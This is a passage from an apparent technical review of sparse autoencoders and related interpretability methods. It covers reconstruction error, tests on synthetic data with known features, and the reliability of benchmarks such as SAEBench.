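The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It levels off at 18.6%, which suggests that wider dictionaries of the same kind would not eliminate the error. But this limit is extrapolated beyond the widths that anyone has measured, and it might not apply to other methods.

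Engels and colleagues could predict part of the error with a linear function of the activation, with an average R² per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72, so the error is not pure noise. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Predictability alone does not show that the error contains undiscovered features, because shrinkage would also produce predictable errors, as would dense structure that a sparse code represents badly.

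It is also unclear how much the error affects the network. Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than moving them equally far in random directions. Lee and Heimersheim found that this gap mostly disappears when the random directions have realistic covariance, though this varies by layer. The errors still do some harm, but no more than other realistic changes.

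The share of variance a component explains can be a very poor guide to its importance. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Gurnee and colleagues used gradients to find, for each word or word piece in a model's vocabulary, the direction that most promotes it now or later in the text. Combinations of 16 such directions captured a median of 6% to 7% of the variance of vectors for various concepts. Swapping this small component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. The models were proprietary, and nobody appears to have replicated the result. If it holds more widely, an SAE that explains 90% of the variance could still miss the part that matters most, and one that explains 65% could lose little of importance.

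### Synthetic data with known features

These doubts don't arise with synthetic data, because researchers choose the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes such a test, which uses 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and SAEs with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them for the most common features.

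The result depends heavily on the method and the data. When features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions and a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while finding almost none of the features, but it does not estimate how many features SAEs miss in a language model.

Most synthetic tests are also poorly suited to gradient-informed methods, because they generate activations from a list of features but have no later layers that use them. Every feature is then a dataset feature, and a method designed to find model features has nothing to find. Toy networks with known computations are better suited, such as those on which researchers tested parameter decomposition or the hand-built XOR network that showed cross-layer transcoders skipping steps. However, these networks are tiny, and researchers often designed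 them to illustrate one method's strengths or another's weaknesses.

### Benchmarks on language models

SAEBench is the broadest published comparison of SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that it evaluates more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using eight measures of reconstruction, readability, concept detection and separation of concepts. The types rank differently depending on the measure. Widening a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and readability for every type, but made feature absorption worse for all except Matryoshka SAEs.

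An audit by Chanin found that some of the scores are also unreliable. Repeating an evaluation on the same SAE with a different seed changed the scores by 0.2% for the most stable measures and by 23% for the least stable. Only 7 of 34 versions of the measures reliably distinguished between SAE variants.

The audit's most serious finding is that trained SAEs can outscore an ideal dictionary on the test of removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Chanin built such a dictionary for synthetic data, with a quarter of the true directions and their exact values, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher. Karvonen used this test to compare local and fine-tuned SAEs, so the lower scores of ReLU SAEs after fine-tuning are weak evidence against training on the output.

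Karvonen's experiments are still among the few that evaluate activation-only and gradient-informed dictionaries on the same independent tests. Other comparisons cover two or three methods at a time, usually in a paper that introduces one of them. Gated SAEs, which reduce shrinkage, and end-to-end SAEs each need about half as many active latents as an ordinary SAE for similar performance. But Shi and colleagues found no study that compares the two under matched conditions or combines them.

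No common benchmark appears to cover all the main methods, from LIB and gradient SAEs to transcoders and parameter decomposition. The methods are hard to compare partly because axes, latents and pieces of weight matrices are different things, so measures such as L0 do not mean the same for all of them. Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions, though the framework does not itself provide comparisons of the methods.

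A shared test could judge decompositions by how well they predict what the network does, instead of by their form. Researchers could train pairs of networks that have the same activations at one layer but use them differently afterwards, like the two colour-and-shape networks. Each method would have to predict the effects of unseen interventions using only the parts it found. A method that returned the same parts for both networks would fail on at least one of them, even if those parts were easy to read.
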